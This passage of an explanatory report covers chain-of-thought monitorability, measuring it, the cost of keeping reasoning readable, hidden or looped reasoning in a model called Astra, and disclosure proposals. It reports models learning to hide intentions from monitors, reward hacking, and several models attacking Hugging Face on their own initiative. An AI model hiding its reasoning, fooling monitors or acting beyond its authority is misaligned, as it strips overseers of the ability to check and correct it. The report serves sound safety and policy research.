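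Labs could train the chain to correct the drift, but that training is also risky. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intentions. Guan and colleagues trained a small model to write chains that made its later actions hard to predict. The chains became much shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three specific topics, and it became slightly harder to monitor on only one of their 13 evaluations.

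A rule against supervising the chain also protects it less than it seems to. A commenter on Korbak and colleagues' paper pointed out that the same network writes both the chain and the answer, so training the answer to look helpful will affect the chain too. Their example was persuading Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, which has nothing to do with getting the right answer. Another commenter replied that DeepSeek-R1 was much worse than an ordinary DeepSeek model at following an instruction about what to write in its reasoning, which suggests that reinforcement learning does separate the two to some extent. Pachocki accepts that the boundary is blurring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

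### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

If a lab accepted drawbacks to keep its models' reasoning readable, that would be good evidence that it values readability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents Guan and colleagues' results, gives the clearest account of those drawbacks.

The researchers measured monitorability by multiplying two rates:

monitorability = share of real cases the monitor detects × share of innocent cases it correctly clears.

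A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

They then pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 100, and used reinforcement learning to train each one on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort so that they could compare a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer and got about as many answers right.

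The smaller model was generally easier to monitor. A large network does more computation for each token, so it can keep more of its reasoning inside the network, while the smaller one has to write more down. But the smaller model also uses more computation overall to answer each question, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Choosing it also means losing some capability, because the large model would give slightly better answers if it used the same computation to think longer.

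Snell and colleagues studied the same trade-off with PaLM, but here it also brings a safety benefit. The larger model is still the better choice for heavy use and very hard problems. OpenAI did not count the extra time users would spend waiting. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend in monitorability. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could be different for other work.

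Questioning the model afterwards takes less compute. The researchers kept the original question, chain of thought and answer in the prompt and asked the model something like whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors did better when they could read the model's new chain of thought, especially if the model had originally thought only briefly. Reading only its reply helped less. A lab could ask such questions only in suspicious cases, so the rest would need no extra compute. However, OpenAI had tried only a few wordings and called the results preliminary.

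Researchers have also proposed a third approach, which trains the chain to be informative without needing examples labelled as good or bad. It rewards the mutual information between a model's chain and its output, meaning how much reading the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the chain.

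Suppose a coding agent cheats on half its tasks. Before reading its chain of thought on a task, a reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it cheated, as with a coin toss. If the chain lets the reader judge with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain has provided about 0.53 bits of information. If the chain looks the same whether or not the agent cheats, it provides no information about cheating.

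The researchers compared this reward with one based directly on a monitor's accuracy, which can't be measured without knowing the right verdict in advance. In several test environments, their method kept chains of thought informative even when other training pushed the model to fool a monitor. It also reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

The method breaks the rule against training the chain, but it does so to make the chain more informative rather than to make it look respectable. Its mathematical goal does not require plain English, however. If a model wrote "Weasel" whenever it cheated and at no other time, anyone who had worked out the code could tell exactly when it cheated. Whether people could read the result would depend on how the trainers estimated the reader's uncertainty and how firmly the model kept the ordinary meanings it had learned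 from human text.

It is harder to tell how much of this tax labs accept. In 2025 OpenAI wrote only that it "may become necessary" to accept the tax as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company says preserving monitorability is a core research goal. OpenAI released Astra anyway, having judged it better aligned than Sol. It also added automated monitoring wherever outside customers' versions of the model use tools, which it says requires significant computing power.

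These decisions suggest that OpenAI values monitoring enough to spend money on it, but not enough to hold back a much more capable model. Korbak and colleagues had similarly asked developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability and other safety evidence. They allowed that a lab might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for much better alignment. They also suggested that a lab might use an earlier version of a model if later training had made it harder to monitor.

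Labs also haven't had to give up much by keeping reasoning in text, because text has had engineering advantages of its own. That may change. In a report on Astra, Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*, which compared more carefully matched models, found training savings of only 7% to 18%, so labs may have less to gain from switching than those figures imply. Kahn also notes that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. The same commercial motive helped persuade OpenAI to conceal o1's chain of thought, and it could lead labs to do less of their reasoning in text.

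Readability better explains why labs keep reasoning in text than why they adopted it, but only OpenAI's conduct gives much evidence that a lab keeps it for that reason. Even at OpenAI, the intended reader is usually a machine, and the company has not yet had to give up a large advantage to keep its models' reasoning readable.

### Whether to limit hidden reasoning

The reports about Astra's architecture made this a public argument. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company had apparently crossed "one of the few redlines" that AI developers have. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that the change was "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one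 of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and said it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

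OpenAI says that it has kept its models' reasoning legible and that the alarm could itself do harm. Its researchers told critics that they had limited how much looping the model used in order to keep its reasoning legible. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If rivals wrongly believed that hidden reasoning had given OpenAI a large advantage, they might rush to copy it. In his essay, Pachocki proposes strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring and combining it with monitors that read a network's internal states directly. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

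Raschka's doubts about how much looping contributed to Astra also make the change look less dramatic. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a round-up of the reaction, says some people read too much into the news about the architecture. But it also calls it frightening that OpenAI depends so heavily on monitoring while admitting that it is becoming less reliable. Someone can think the alarm about looping was exaggerated and still worry about monitoring, because better pretraining also lets models reason without text.

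The labs had already endorsed a mild limit on hidden reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum advised developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of interpreting models give similar insight. The advice applies only when "all else" is equal, so a lab can use hidden reasoning without contradicting it if the lab expects that to make its model better or cheaper.

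Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends disclosure instead of a ban. Companies would report their models' opaque serial depth, which is how much consecutive computation a model can do between readable points. The reports would cover any general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Early reporting matters because a design is easier to abandon before a company has built its products around it.

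Outside evaluators would verify the figures without having to see the designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. A company could publish the depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's, which would reveal less about how its own model works. Redwood also wants outsiders to review evidence on monitorability about every six months, and each company to publish a policy on how it trades monitorability against performance. It admits that companies would have to reveal some intellectual property.

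Measuring depth alone could miss problems such as agents exchanging hidden states, which would let them communicate in ways nobody could read while adding little to the measured depth. Redwood therefore also asks companies to describe how their agents communicate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes measuring the text directly, using four indicators: how natural the chain reads, how faithful it is, how often a monitor detects misconduct, and how much access to the chain improves monitoring. An audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

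Some people want a firmer commitment from labs. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, a participant argues that monitoring tests alone would make models look safer than they are, and suggests that labs should accept limits on both test results and architecture. An architectural limit is easier to check in advance, but it could forbid a harmless design and still permit an ordinary transformer whose chain of thought reveals very little.

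European rules already require some disclosure. TNW explains that companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release a model. The report must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the work. But if a model's reasoning is hidden, its inputs and outputs may not show why it acted that way.

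The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter treat this as a problem of accountability in *Suspicious Minds* (2026). They begin with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at other labs, and argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Whatever the labs' own motives, this argument gives courts and regulators a reason to want readable records, and to prefer text that a person can follow over text that only another model can interpret.

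Korbak and colleagues argue that a permanent commitment to preserve chains of thought exactly as they are now could prevent companies from training a model's reasoning steps directly, which might one day make models much safer. Redwood's proposal largely avoids this problem because it would let a company change how its models reason if it published evidence of the effects and let outsiders check that evidence.
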